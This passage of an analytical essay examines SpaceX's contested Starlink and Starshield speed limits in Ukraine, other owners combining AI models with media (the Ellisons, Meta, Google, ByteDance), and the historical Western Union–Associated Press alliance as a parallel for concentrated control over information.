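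A speed limit was a poor way to enforce a rule against offensive strikes. It stops interceptors defending a city as well as drones flying to attack a refinery, and it doesn't stop slow drones carrying bombs.

### The restrictions reported in November

The recovery did not last. On 12 November Zelensky said that Starshield had been widely disrupted for several days, along the front and over occupied territory, and that the speed limit was again 161 km/h. According to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine*, he said that some Russian attacks had got through because interceptors could not fly fast enough.

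SpaceX told Axios that it had changed nothing, according to UNN's *SpaceX опровергла изменения после сообщений о новом сбое Starshield для Украины*. It told the Ukrainians that a technical issue was the cause. By 15 November, Kyiv had received no further explanation of why the limit had applied over occupied territory for five days in a row.

On 2 December Rubio said he had checked on Starlink the previous evening and it was working as intended. The same day the Ukrainian foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Ukraine could use Starlink but that speed limits remained, according to h.ua's *США й Україна розійшлися в оцінці роботи Starlink* (2026), a Ukrainian news digest. Both statements could be true if Rubio meant ordinary connections and Sybiha meant fast drones.

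Starshield's status is more confusing. Militarnyi's *Rubio* (2026) quotes the secretary of state as saying that Starshield was not yet operating in Ukraine because the contracts were unfinished. A month earlier, Denys Sienik, the senior diplomat at Ukraine's embassy in Washington, had said that Ukraine's existing Starshield contract would expire in mid-2027. Rubio's statement also conflicts with SpaceX's report to Kyiv of a technical fault, since a service that has not started cannot have one. He may have meant a new agreement covering strikes inside Russia, the use he had mentioned in October, but he did not say so.

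### Who decided

The public accounts conflict, and nobody outside SpaceX and the US government knows who ordered the limits or whether they all came from one decision.

| Who gave the account | Starlink | Starshield |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | SpaceX enforced its terms | The US military and the president decide any limits |
| Trump administration | Working normally, by December | The White House ordered nothing |
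| Reuters' sources | No order reported | An order came from inside the White House |
| SpaceX, in November | No public explanation | No change, only a technical issue |

Musk's two statements could both be true if they refer to different services. SpaceX could have chosen to restrict Starlink while the government restricted Starshield. But it would be a remarkable coincidence for two separate decisions to take effect at the same time, and Musk's explanation for Starlink would still not account for the Starshield limit.

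The timing made Ukrainians suspect Washington. Trump had just announced a deal to buy Russian diesel and was pressing Kyiv to stop striking Russian refineries (CNA, *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal, Musk says Kyiv violated terms*, 2026). This gives Washington a motive but does not show that anyone acted on it.

The dropouts at 110 to 120 km/h were probably an unintended side effect, since they occurred well below the limit and SpaceX fixed them within days. The limit itself looks deliberate, because a fault would be unlikely to begin at exactly 100 miles per hour. The limit returned at the same speed in November, which makes a purely technical explanation harder to believe, though a software update could have restored an old setting by mistake.

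On 2 December, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that NATO still could not tell who was responsible for the cap. Sienik said that Ukraine had asked the Pentagon, the White House and SpaceX, and that "nobody provided answers" (*Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says*, The Straits Times, 2026). SpaceX's record of changes to the network and the Starshield contract's terms on who may set limits would probably settle the question. Prominent Democrats in Congress wrote to Musk in October. Their party won control of Congress in November, so from January 2027 congressional committees will be able to demand documents instead of asking for them.

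The arrangement between SpaceX and Washington makes this kind of uncertainty likely. Six former senior officials told Reuters that the Biden and Trump administrations had repeatedly asked SpaceX to turn Starlink on or off abroad (*US has for years asked Musk to alter Starlink service in Ukraine*, The Straits Times, 2026). Under Biden, the requests included cutting off Iran-allied militias in Yemen and Lebanon. When a government makes private requests and a company carries them out, each can plausibly blame the other, and the people who lose their connection don't know whom to persuade to restore it.

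### Blocking and opening access to information

Starlink's restrictions in Ukraine applied to moving equipment, regardless of the data it carried. The clearest case of Starlink blocking particular content is in Brazil, where it blocked X, its sister company, under a court order. There is no public evidence that Starlink has slowed a rival platform or chatbot, or given priority to X and Grok. It is unsettled whether American law would forbid either practice.

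In March 2022 Musk said that some governments, though not Ukraine's, had told Starlink to block Russian news outlets, and that it would not do so "unless at gunpoint". Governments have since tried to ensure that satellite internet companies comply with their orders. India's rules of May 2025, for example, require these companies to be able to block websites and cut off service in particular areas.

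Starlink has also given people information their governments wanted to keep from them, most notably in Iran. Iran has never licensed the service, and smugglers bring in the terminals. Musk activated coverage during the 2022 protests after the Biden administration asked for it, according to officials who spoke to Reuters. The Trump administration made similar requests after American and Israeli strikes in 2025 and 2026, hoping to help anti-government protesters communicate. When Iran shut down the internet during the January 2026 protests, SpaceX waived its fees and some users got videos out through Starlink, although the authorities jammed its signals and searched for dishes.

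Iran had about 50,000 terminals at the time, by a common estimate, for some 90 million people. Few Iranians could go online this way, but those who did could send footage to foreign broadcasters and websites, which then reached many more people. A satellite link can therefore matter a great deal to public knowledge even when few people use it.

SpaceX does not provide access everywhere. Starlink is unavailable in China, and Musk said in 2022 that Beijing had sought assurances that he would not sell it there. In January 2026 Uganda's regulator said that Starlink had switched off unlicensed terminals shortly before a national election, during which the government shut down the internet. Iran had also objected to unlicensed terminals, but SpaceX complied only with Uganda. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as American policy towards Iran, but a private company, sometimes at Washington's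 request, is choosing which governments' censorship to defy.

### From connection to narrative

The events in Ukraine are direct evidence of power over who can connect, but only indirect evidence of power over what people believe. Somebody changed a setting, or failed to correct one, and crews hundreds of kilometres apart lost contact with their drones. But a reporter with a stationary terminal could still send a story, and civilians could still read the news. Cutting service to a whole area would be different, because everybody there without another connection would be unable to do either.

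Dependence on a network might also make people careful about criticising its owner, which would be a subtler form of narrative control. Zelensky's behaviour suggests that any such effect was limited, although other officials may have kept quiet. He accused SpaceX of causing Ukrainian deaths while his troops still needed its service. In early November he told the German broadcaster ZDF that Ukraine was grateful to SpaceX but did not like Musk's position on the war.

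Musk's ownership of X mattered mainly because the argument took place there. He gave both of his explanations on X and also suggested there that it was time for Zelensky to go. Zelensky used X to announce the return of full speeds. Musk therefore controlled both the satellite network in dispute and the ranking of posts about it. This would be a problem only if X had favoured his account or hidden his opponents', and there is no evidence that it did.

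Researchers could look for it by repeating Graham and Andrejevic's before-and-after comparison for Musk, Zelensky and Ukrainian officials, or by asking Grok and its rivals who restricted Starshield. A clear difference would be a much better example than the speed limit of joint ownership adding to epistemic power. The known facts do not show that SpaceX used the network to gain anything for X or Grok.

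### Europe's search for alternatives

European governments responded to the October limits by renewing their efforts to build their own networks. In *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*, Tucker and Lawrence (2026) described militaries rushing to find alternatives. The existing European systems are much smaller than Starlink, and the largest new one is years away. The figures below were current at the start of 2026.

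| Network | Satellites | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink | More than 9,000 | In service |
| OneWeb, owned by the French company Eutelsat | About 650 | In service, with 440 replacements on order |
| GOVSATCOM, an EU pool of capacity for governments | 8, already owned by member states | In service since January 2026 |
| IRIS², the EU's planned network | About 290 | First services in 2029, with the full network later |

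IRIS² is the main European project. The European Commission signed a contract for it in December 2024 with a consortium led by Eutelsat, SES and Hispasat, at an expected cost of €10.6 billion. It will offer secure links to governments and commercial broadband to others. Germany has also been planning its own military constellation of about 100 satellites.

OneWeb is the closest European substitute today, and Germany has paid for its use in Ukraine. But Eutelsat said in April 2025 that it had fewer than 1,000 terminals there, whereas Ukraine had tens of thousands of Starlink dishes. OneWeb's terminals have also generally been larger and more expensive, which is a serious drawback on a small drone that will probably be lost.

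A European network could weaken Musk's power without matching Starlink. If Ukraine could keep its interceptors and command posts connected through a second operator, a sudden limit on Starlink would do less damage, and a threat to impose one would be less persuasive. A second network would do less for ordinary households in remote areas, which are unlikely to pay for two satellite connections. European governments would also gain the power to cut people off, and Ukraine would have to trust them to use it more openly than SpaceX and Washington did in October.

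## Other owners who combine AI with media: the Ellisons, Meta, Google and ByteDance

Several other owners combine AI with media, and some reach far more people than SpaceX does. SpaceX is unusual because one man holds more than four-fifths of its votes, openly pursues political aims and controls a network that some users cannot replace.

| Owner | AI model | Platforms and news | Infrastructure | Voting control |
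|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Grok | X | Starlink, data centres | Elon Musk, more than 80% |
| Ellison family | No frontier model | CBS News, CNN, 15% of TikTok's US venture | Oracle's data centres | David Ellison at Skydance; Larry Ellison has about 40% of Oracle |
| Meta | Meta AI | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Data centres, undersea cables | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% |
| Google | Gemini | Search, YouTube | Android, data centres, undersea cables | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, about 52% together |
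| ByteDance | Doubao | Douyin, TikTok abroad, 19.9% of TikTok's US venture | Data centres | Zhang Yiming, reportedly more than half |

### The Ellisons and TikTok

Larry Ellison co-founded Oracle, a software and cloud computing company. Oracle has no frontier model, but it rents data centres to companies that do. Its largest tenant is OpenAI, which reportedly agreed in 2025 to buy $300 billion of computing over about five years. Oracle could refuse to serve OpenAI, at great cost, but it has no obvious way to change what ChatGPT tells people.

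Oracle is much more directly involved in the content at TikTok. A 2024 US law required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to give up control of the app's US business or face a ban. In January 2026 ByteDance and a group of investors set up a joint venture to run the parts that had worried Congress. *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, a press release from Silver Lake, one of the investors, gives the terms. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX own 15% each, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. The venture retrains the recommendation system on American users' data and decides what content to allow. Oracle hosts the system in its cloud and helps review the code, but it has only one of the seven directors, so it cannot set the ranking by itself.

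ByteDance is the biggest single shareholder, and its own American companies still sell the advertising. It was not fully clear who owned the algorithm, according to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026). The Justice Department nevertheless concluded in July that federal employees could use TikTok again, as Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) reported.

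The app has more than 200 million American users. Ortutay (2025) cited a Pew survey in which 43% of adults under 30 said they regularly got news there, more than on any other social media app.

Within days of the venture's launch, users accused it of censorship. Some new videos showed zero views, and TikTok blocked some private messages that mentioned Jeffrey Epstein. California governor Gavin Newsom's office said it had confirmed cases of TikTok suppressing criticism of Trump and announced a review, but gave no details, according to The Star's *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism* (2026). TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. Arab News' *Oracle says data center outage causing issues faced by US TikTok users* (2026) reported that Oracle had confirmed that bad weather cut the power at one of its sites.

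The power failure is a good explanation for the missing views, because slow loading and failed uploads began at the same time. It is a less obvious explanation for why messages containing a particular name failed. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a TikTok spokesman said the exact cause of that problem was still under review.

Outsiders would struggle to settle the matter by counting views. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites an analysis of videos about Israel and Gaza in which pro-Palestinian videos had nearly five times the average views of pro-Israel videos but a lower median. A few huge hits had pulled up the average, so researchers could use the same data to allege either favouritism or suppression. The number of cases they find also depends on whether they count videos or accounts. If TikTok restricted one account with 50 videos, they could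 report 50 cases of suppression or one.

Any conservative slant in TikTok's feed today could predate the new owners. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes a study of the 2024 campaign, when ByteDance still ran the feed, in which TikTok pushed accounts towards right-leaning videos even if they had started with left-leaning ones.

### The Ellisons' two news networks

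The family has far firmer control of its news business. Larry's son David took over Paramount, which owns CBS, in August 2025. On 6 October 2026 Paramount completed its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN, and renamed the combined company Skydance (Fischer, 2026, *Paramount closes historic $110B deal for Warner Bros. Discovery to create Skydance*). Larry Ellison had agreed to guarantee billions of dollars of the financing.

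Paramount Skydance's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed in June, states that an Ellison family company held all the Class A shares, the only shares with a vote on directors, and that David Ellison might count as controlling it. In that respect his position was stronger than Musk's at SpaceX, where the public has some votes. The directors included Oracle's executive vice chair, the head of Larry Ellison's investment firm and the chief legal officer of Silver Lake, Oracle's partner in TikTok. These people could easily coordinate the family's interests in television and TikTok, although nobody has shown that they do.

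Small shareholders can go to court more easily at Skydance than at SpaceX because they don't need to own 3% of the company. An individual investor has sued in *Robbins v Ellison* (2026). The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group that owns Skydance stock, demanded internal records in May to investigate possible misconduct by Ellison and other directors (*Books and Records Demand*, 2026). Neither has proved its allegations.

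The clearest dispute over content so far was at CBS, where David Ellison had chosen Bari Weiss to run CBS News. In December 2025, shortly before broadcast, Weiss pulled a *60 Minutes* report about a prison in El Salvador where the Trump administration had sent Venezuelan migrants. The correspondent, Sharyn Alfonsi, told colleagues that lawyers had already cleared the report and that the decision was political. Weiss replied that the report was not ready and needed more from the administration's side. CBS broadcast it the following month with added material. Ellison is not known to have ordered the decision, but an owner may be able to influence coverage just by choosing the editor.

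The government has also influenced CBS. Paramount's previous owners paid Trump $16 million to settle a lawsuit about the editing of a *60 Minutes* interview, and federal regulators approved the sale to Ellison a few weeks later. *CNN now has a new owner* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said while complaining about CNN's war coverage that "the sooner David Ellison takes over that network, the better".

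Ellison has promised both networks complete editorial independence and kept CNN's editor-in-chief, Mark Thompson. Skydance also settled a lawsuit by 12 states that had tried to stop the merger, agreeing to create a board of five experienced journalists to monitor the newsrooms and resolve disputes between journalists and management. However, the company's directors, chaired by Ellison, will appoint the five journalists, who will report to them.

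Cost cutting may reduce the variety of news reporting sooner than politics does. Skydance has $87.5 billion of debt. Megan Duncan, a journalism professor, told Grantham-Philips that CNN and *60 Minutes* might share the findings of one interview instead of each reporting the story. Viewers who saw both could then mistake the shared reporting for two separate reports.

Musk is now an investor in Skydance. Goswami (2026) broke the news in October in *Elon Musk makes $1 billion investment in Ellison's Skydance*, and Ellison confirmed in November that Musk was a shareholder. Passantino (2026), in *Skydancing Around Musk*, found no instance of CNN or CBS News disclosing the stake to viewers when covering Musk, but also no obvious sign of softer coverage. Both networks replied that they were editorially independent. According to Manfredi (2026), in *David Ellison Confirms Elon Musk Is a Skydance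 Shareholder*, Ellison also promised that HBO Max, Skydance's streaming service, would still show Alex Gibney's documentary *Musk*.

If Musk bought shares of the kind the public holds, he probably has no vote at Skydance. But the investment gives Ellison a reason to keep Musk happy, particularly since Ellison said he would be "thrilled" to do more business with him. That could weaken the check that rival news organisations provide on Grok, X and Starlink, even without common ownership.

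### Meta

Meta joins its model to its platforms at least as closely as SpaceX does. It has built its assistant, Meta AI, into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and has used its ownership of WhatsApp to keep rival chatbots off the service. An average of 3.58 billion people used at least one of the company's apps each day in December 2025. Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, owns about 13% of the shares but has a majority of the votes because each of his shares carries ten votes.

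Meta has changed its policies under pressure from both American parties. In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to a congressional committee that senior Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed the company in 2021 to remove posts about Covid-19, including jokes. He called the pressure wrong and regretted not objecting more openly, but accepted that Meta had made the decisions to remove posts. The White House said it had encouraged responsible action to protect public health.

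In January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg ended Meta's American fact-checking programme and announced that its apps would recommend more political posts. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. When a reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to his threats, Trump answered "probably".

Meta has also steered its model. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted to remove the bias. It reported that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean half as often as the previous version, at a rate comparable to Grok's. Outsiders can't judge Meta's claim of neutrality without knowing how it chose and scored the questions.

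### Google

Google owns a model, Gemini, and two of the main places where people look for information, Search and YouTube. It also makes Android, the operating system on most of the world's smartphones, and owns all or part of many undersea cables. The cables give it less power over access than Starlink has in a remote area, because most connected countries have several cables with different owners. Android matters more, since Google can use it to put Gemini in front of people who never looked for a chatbot.

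By July 2025 the AI summaries in Google's search results reached more than 2 billion people a month. Pew tracked Americans' browsing that March and found that people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. Some of that difference may come from the kinds of question that produce summaries. People clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with one, so few readers checked a summary against its sources.

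Google's founders, Page and Brin, control its parent company, Alphabet, only if they vote together, and a professional chief executive, Sundar Pichai, runs the company. Unlike Musk, the founders have seldom campaigned publicly for a political cause. American courts have ruled that Google illegally maintained monopolies in search and advertising technology, but those cases concerned competition rather than slanted content.

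In February 2024, Gemini drew Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers, in Google's best-known failure at steering. Google said it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. Pichai told staff the results were "completely unacceptable", and Google stopped Gemini from drawing people for about six months. xAI also got results it had not wanted when it made Grok less cautious.

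### ByteDance

In China, ByteDance owns Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots, and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Doubao passed 100 million daily users in late 2025, and Douyin has several times as many. The founder, Zhang Yiming, has about a fifth of the shares and reportedly more than half of the votes. But a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and appointed one of its three directors.

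The government also regulates what chatbots may say. Rules in force since August 2023 require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid answers that encourage the overthrow of the state. A technical standard from 2024 explains how a company should test for this:

- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

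The limit on refusals makes censorship harder to notice. Users would realize that a chatbot was censored if it refused every political question, but they may think it candid if it answers most of them in approved terms.

In April 2018, Chinese regulators ordered ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for sharing jokes, because they considered the content vulgar. Zhang apologised publicly, saying that the product had departed from socialist values, and promised to increase the company's content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

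Joint ownership adds little to this kind of narrative control. If ByteDance sold Doubao, the buyer would have to follow the same rules, as Doubao's competitors already do. Chinese users who compare chatbots from different owners may therefore find the same account in all of them.

### What separates SpaceX from the others

No company in the table is controlled by a widely dispersed group of owners. TikTok's American venture comes closest, since nobody holds more than a fifth of it. One investor therefore can't impose a view as easily, but users also have more trouble knowing whom to blame when a video disappears.

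Founder control does not seem to make a company more resistant to government pressure. Paramount settled with Trump for $16 million. Meta paid him $25 million, Google's YouTube $24.5 million and X reportedly about $10 million to settle lawsuits over the suspension of his accounts. Legal experts had thought the suits against the platforms were unlikely to succeed. The four companies had different owners with different politics, but all four had business before the federal government.

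Musk's openness about his aims has one advantage for the public, since it prompts people to test Grok for his opinions. An owner who says nothing about politics might attract fewer tests, so a small slant in Google's summaries could last longer than a large one in Grok.

A company that owns its infrastructure depends less on suppliers. X can draw on the rest of SpaceX for computing and money, while TikTok's American venture relies on Oracle's cloud and had to explain the disruption when an Oracle data centre lost power. But Oracle's data centres give the Ellisons less power over customers than Starlink gives Musk, because customers such as OpenAI can rent from several other cloud companies.

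### Whether Google and Meta have more epistemic power

One argument that Google or Meta is the greater danger is based on audience size. Google's summaries reached about 17 times as many people a month in 2025 as Grok's features did in March 2026. If a slant in Grok moved each user's opinion by 1.7 points, Google could produce the same total change with a slant that moved each reader's opinion by 0.1 points. Researchers would struggle to measure an effect that small, and readers would probably not notice the slant.

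The comparison exaggerates Google's and Meta's advantage, because many Google searches are for things like recipes or opening hours, and much WhatsApp use is private chat. Figures for news are more relevant. In the 2025 Pew survey, 12% of American adults regularly got news on X, compared with 38% on Facebook and 35% on YouTube. Meta and Google still lead X, but only by a factor of about three.

Google and Meta sell advertising to people of every political persuasion, and the risk of losing money by openly taking sides discourages crude steering. That risk is a weaker restraint on a slant too small to notice, and Zuckerberg's changes of policy show that the owner of a mass-market platform will still adjust it to suit a new government.

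By Harris's standard, which counts power whether or not it is used, Google has more epistemic power than SpaceX in most countries, and Meta probably does too. SpaceX has more in places where Starlink is the only connection. Musk has also shown more willingness to use his power for political ends, and fewer people inside his company could stop him.

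## Western Union and the Associated Press: the telegraph and the news

The closest historical parallel to SpaceX is the alliance between Western Union and the Associated Press (AP), two American organisations with different owners. After 1866 Western Union ran nearly all of the country's telegraph lines, and the AP, an agency run by newspapers, supplied most of their national news. A contract gave the two many of the advantages of a merger. The legal response was slow, and the AP's members could keep local competitors out of the agency until 1945.

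### How the alliance worked

Western Union absorbed its main surviving rival in 1866 and then held more than 90% of the telegraph business, according to Blondheim's *Rehearsal for media regulation*. By 1867 AP was a coalition of regional associations in which the New York newspapers held the strongest position. Contemporaries called the pair "a double-headed monopoly". Almost everyone who could read saw AP's dispatches in a newspaper, though few Americans ever sent a telegram.

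Western Union gave AP rates that no competitor could match, and AP protected Western Union from disparagement in the press, according to Revolutions in Communication's *Three monopolies that built the telegraph*. Techdirt's *The Telegraph And Natural Monopolies In Communications* explains that AP's newspapers had to use Western Union and could not support a competing telegraph company.

By Western Union's 1869 figures, a newspaper that ordered a separate 1,000-word report would have paid about 20 times the average press rate. *The proposed union of the telegraph and postal systems*, the company's pamphlet against a government telegraph, put its press traffic at about 295 million words a year, for which newspapers paid $521,509, or $1.77 per thousand words. A newspaper that ordered a separate report paid the full rate for the first 100 words, two-thirds of it for the next 400 and half for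 the next 500. The average telegram cost 57 cents, normally for ten words, so a separate report of 1,000 words would have cost about $35.

Much of that gap came from a real saving. An operator in New York could send one report to 17 towns at the same time, and the company's total seems to count the words once for each newspaper that received them. A new agency could have saved money in the same way only if it already had clients in all those towns and Western Union agreed to treat it like AP.

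The alliance therefore foreclosed competition in both news and telegraphy. A new press agency needed a national telegraph network, and only Western Union had one. A new telegraph company needed customers who sent a lot every night, and the largest group of them had promised its business to Western Union.

It is harder to tell how far the alliance silenced criticism. William Orton, Western Union's president, wrote in 1873 that the press was "almost unanimously opposed" to a government telegraph (Western Union's *A Letter to the Postmaster-General*). Editors had their own reasons to agree, since the company had warned that one government scheme would quadruple the cost of their news. But an editor who wanted to attack Western Union had to consider what would happen to the paper if AP cut off its service.

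AP's reach also made it likely that a careful reader who bought two newspapers with opposite politics would find the same dispatch in both and mistake it for two independent reports.

In *News Over the Wires*, a summary of Blondheim's book, Blevins dates the partnership between Western Union and the Associated Press (AP) to 1867–1881 and describes an incomplete and unstable monopoly. AP had to keep renegotiating with Western Union, and its New York and western members quarrelled with each other.

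### The election of 1876

On election night in November 1876, the Democrat Samuel Tilden seemed to have beaten the Republican Rutherford Hayes. Both parties then claimed South Carolina, Florida and Louisiana, along with one of Oregon's electors. A commission of eight Republicans and seven Democrats settled the disputes in Hayes's favour by party-line votes, and he won 185 electoral votes to 184.

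Historians claim that AP slanted its coverage, that Western Union leaked the Democrats' telegrams, and that the telegraph monopoly changed the election result.

There is good evidence for the slant. The legal scholar Tim Wu writes that AP ran story after story about Hayes's honesty and left out his scandals (*America's First Lesson in the Power and Peril of Concentrated Control*, an extract from his 2010 book *The Master Switch*). William Henry Smith, who managed AP's western branch, was a friend of Hayes. *Disputed Election*, a chapter of a Hayes biography (Hoogenboom, 1995), describes Smith passing on reports from Republicans who were trying to win over southern Democrats, and continuing the effort after Hayes lost interest. A senior manager of the main national news agency was thus working for one side of a dispute that the agency was reporting. Democrats nicknamed the agency the "Hayessociated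 Press" (Lasar, 2011).

The evidence for the leak is much weaker. Wu says that Western Union secretly gave the Hayes campaign access to its rivals' telegrams, but his account of the leak doesn't quote any telegrams or name a witness. Lasar names AP's agent Smith as the go-between. Western Union could have done it, because it kept a copy of every telegram, as History News Network points out.

History News Network instead says that Western Union leaked a telegram to The New York Times on election night to stop Hayes from conceding. Hoogenboom explains that night's events without a leak. Daniel Sickles, a Republican general on his way home from supper, stopped at party headquarters, read the returns and saw that Hayes could still win. He telegraphed Republicans in four states to hold on. The managing editor of the Times reached the same conclusion from encouraging reports and a hint that the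 Democrats were unsure. In the traditional version, the hint was a message from Democrats asking the Times for its count.

Some Democratic telegrams became public, but too late to help Hayes win. According to American Heritage, copies from Western Union's files reached the press a few years later and revealed that Democrats had tried to bribe the boards that certified the votes. Later writers may have confused this leak with an earlier one. Another American Heritage article says that a committee House Democrats set up in 1878 to discredit Hayes's victory found nothing of substance against him.

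The sociologist Paul Starr said in an interview, WNYC Studios' *Creation of the Media*, that the monopoly "helped throw the election in one direction rather than another". Wu goes further and suggests that Hayes might never have become president without the secret telegrams. The election was decided by one electoral vote, so almost anything could have changed the result. Louisiana's Republican board threw out 15,000 votes, 13,000 of them Democratic, which alone was enough to change the winner.

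Starr's claim is more defensible because it depends only on the coverage having been slanted, though nobody has measured how many votes the coverage changed. Wu is also less cautious about how the dispute ended, repeating the story that Democrats gave up the presidency in return for the removal of federal troops from the South. The Hayes Presidential Library and Museums' *Stubborn myth of corrupt deal regarding Hayes persists 150 years later* (2026) argues instead that the crisis was nearly over and Republicans did not need a deal. The library has an interest in Hayes's reputation, but Hoogenboom also shows Hayes refusing to make new commitments.

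### Early duties to serve everyone

States were the first to apply common carriage to communications. In 1848, New York passed a law requiring telegraph companies to accept messages from anyone, including other telegraph companies, and to send them impartially and in the order received. But the law let companies give news for publication priority over other messages. It protected merchants from unfair treatment better than it protected new press agencies.

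Wu oversimplifies in writing that nobody thought common carriage applied to the telegraph in the 1870s. Courts generally did not hold telegraph companies liable for garbled messages as they held railways liable for lost freight, but the Supreme Court said in 1894 that telegraph companies had to serve all customers alike. In 1901 it upheld an award to a Nebraska newspaper that Western Union had charged more than a rival paper for the same service. A newspaper could therefore win without a new statute, but it needed the money and patience to sue, and its victory did not set rates for anyone else.

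Congress first responded to the monopoly with the Telegraph Act of 1866, which let telegraph companies build along post roads and across public land. In return, the companies gave government messages priority at rates set by the postmaster general. The government could also buy their lines after five years at a price set by independent appraisers. The act gave officials no power over the rates the public or the press paid.

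In *The Telegraph Act of 1866*, Wolff calls the debate behind the act a bold response to a monopoly of unprecedented size. The act also proved useful to Western Union, whose president, William Orton, argued that it was a binding agreement under which the government could buy the company but could not in fairness compete with it. Congress neither bought Western Union nor set up a competing telegraph.

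The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 made telegraph and telephone companies common carriers for interstate messages. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways, could now strike down rates that were unreasonable or that unfairly favored some customers over others. Companies could still charge less for press messages than for other messages, so AP could keep a low rate as long as competing agencies got it too.

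A rival agency had needed this rule in 1867, but it came 44 years after Western Union won its monopoly and, by Blevins's dating, almost 30 years after the alliance ended. The rule also did not end exclusive dealing. The Heinl Radio Business Letter (1935) reported that Western Union still had exclusive contracts with 1,316 hotels.

### What the telephone changed

The telephone did more than any of these laws to end Western Union's dominance of long-distance communication. *Western Union*, a company history on the engineering history site ETHW, calls the telephone a far more serious challenge than the campaign for a government telegraph. Gardiner Hubbard, a Boston lawyer, supported both, promoting a postal telegraph in Congress for years and helping to finance Alexander Graham Bell's research.

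Technology did this with help from the law. Western Union entered the telephone business, and Bell's company sued it for infringing Bell's patents. They settled in 1879 with a contract that left telephones to Bell and telegrams to Western Union, as Hochfelder's *Constructing an Industrial Divide* explains. If the patents had been weaker, Western Union might have gained a telephone monopoly as well.

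AT&T, Bell's parent company, bought control of Western Union in 1909 and agreed to sell its stake in 1913 under a settlement with the Justice Department. *Historical Perspectives on Federal Regulation of the Media* (American Historical Association, 2024) describes the settlement as a landmark in communications regulation. Starr sees such events as part of a healthy American pattern in which the company that dominated an old medium generally did not get control of the next one. He worried that media conglomerates had broken this pattern.

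In *Telegraphs for the 1 Percent, Telephones for the People*, the historian Richard John argues that regulation also helped the telephone to spread. He contrasts the lightly regulated telegraph, which remained a technological backwater for a small elite, with the highly regulated telephone, which reached ordinary people. The comparison is suggestive, but telephones were also easier to use, since callers could talk to each other from home.

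According to Time, the telegraph mattered so little by 1943 that Congress exempted it from antitrust law to let Western Union buy its last major competitor. But the telephone had not opened AP to more newspapers, because a newspaper with a telephone still needed somebody to gather news from places where it had no reporters.

### How the courts opened the Associated Press

AP reorganised in the 1890s. According to *The International Distribution of News* (2014), the Chicago publisher Victor Lawson drew up AP's new bylaws with executives of a competing agency in the winter of 1892–93, and at first hoped that their cooperation would stifle other rivals.

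In 1900 the Illinois Supreme Court nearly turned the Associated Press into a common carrier. AP had tried to punish a Chicago newspaper, the *Inter Ocean*, for buying news from a competitor. The court ruled that AP's business had become so important to the public that the agency had to supply any newspaper willing to pay, on the same terms. AP avoided the ruling by dissolving its Illinois corporation and reincorporating in New York, where the law let it choose its members.

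AP's later bylaws barred members from selling its news to outsiders and let each member block a local competitor from joining. An applicant could overcome the veto only with the votes of four-fifths of the members, which was nearly impossible, as Daniel Crane explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Collaboration and Competition in Information and News During Antitrust's Formative Era*. There were only four contested applications between 1929 and 1941, and all failed.

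Le (2024), in *Network Competition and Exclusive Contracts*, found that these rules helped AP's main rival, the United Press, to grow, because newspapers shut out of AP created demand for it. The exclusion still put newcomers at a disadvantage. By 1942 AP's members had 96% of morning newspaper circulation and 77% of evening circulation. Of the 65 morning papers that sold more than 50,000 copies a day, only the *Chicago Sun* was not a member.

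Marshall Field founded the *Sun* to support President Roosevelt's New Deal and oppose the conservative *Chicago Tribune*, which blocked the *Sun*'s application to join AP. Field persuaded the Justice Department to sue AP in 1942. AP argued that the First Amendment protected the press from such government interference. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1945. Justice Hugo Black wrote that "Freedom to publish means freedom for all and not for some."

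Under the Court's ruling, AP could still turn down an applicant, but no longer to protect a member from competition. The lower court kept the power to act if discrimination continued. The *Sun* soon became a member.

Black's reasoning was narrower than that sentence suggests. Judge Learned Hand, who had heard the case in the lower court, thought the public's interest in news from many sources strengthened the government's case. Black treated the case as one about an ordinary restraint of trade, like one in tiles or lumber. The government would have won on either reasoning, because antitrust law in 1945 was strict. Crane argues that the choice between them matters more now that antitrust cases usually depend on prices or efficiency.

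### How far the parallel goes

SpaceX gives Grok a live stream of X's posts that rival developers cannot use to train their models, much as Western Union gave AP telegraph rates that rival agencies could not get. In both cases, control of one layer makes it harder for rivals to compete in another.

Western Union and AP did this by contract, which suggests that joint ownership is not essential. If a regulator made SpaceX sell X, the new owner could still sign an exclusive agreement with Grok's owner unless the law forbade it. But a contract is easier to break than a merger. AP's members could dispute the terms and seek a better offer, whereas X has no separate shareholders who could demand one.

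Western Union and AP also had far fewer competitors than Starlink and Grok do. The comparison with Western Union is fairer in places where Starlink is people's only connection.

Western Union's clerks could read every telegram they handled, but encryption hides most of what Starlink's customers send. Grok is closer to the telegraph office in this respect, because people type their questions directly to the company.

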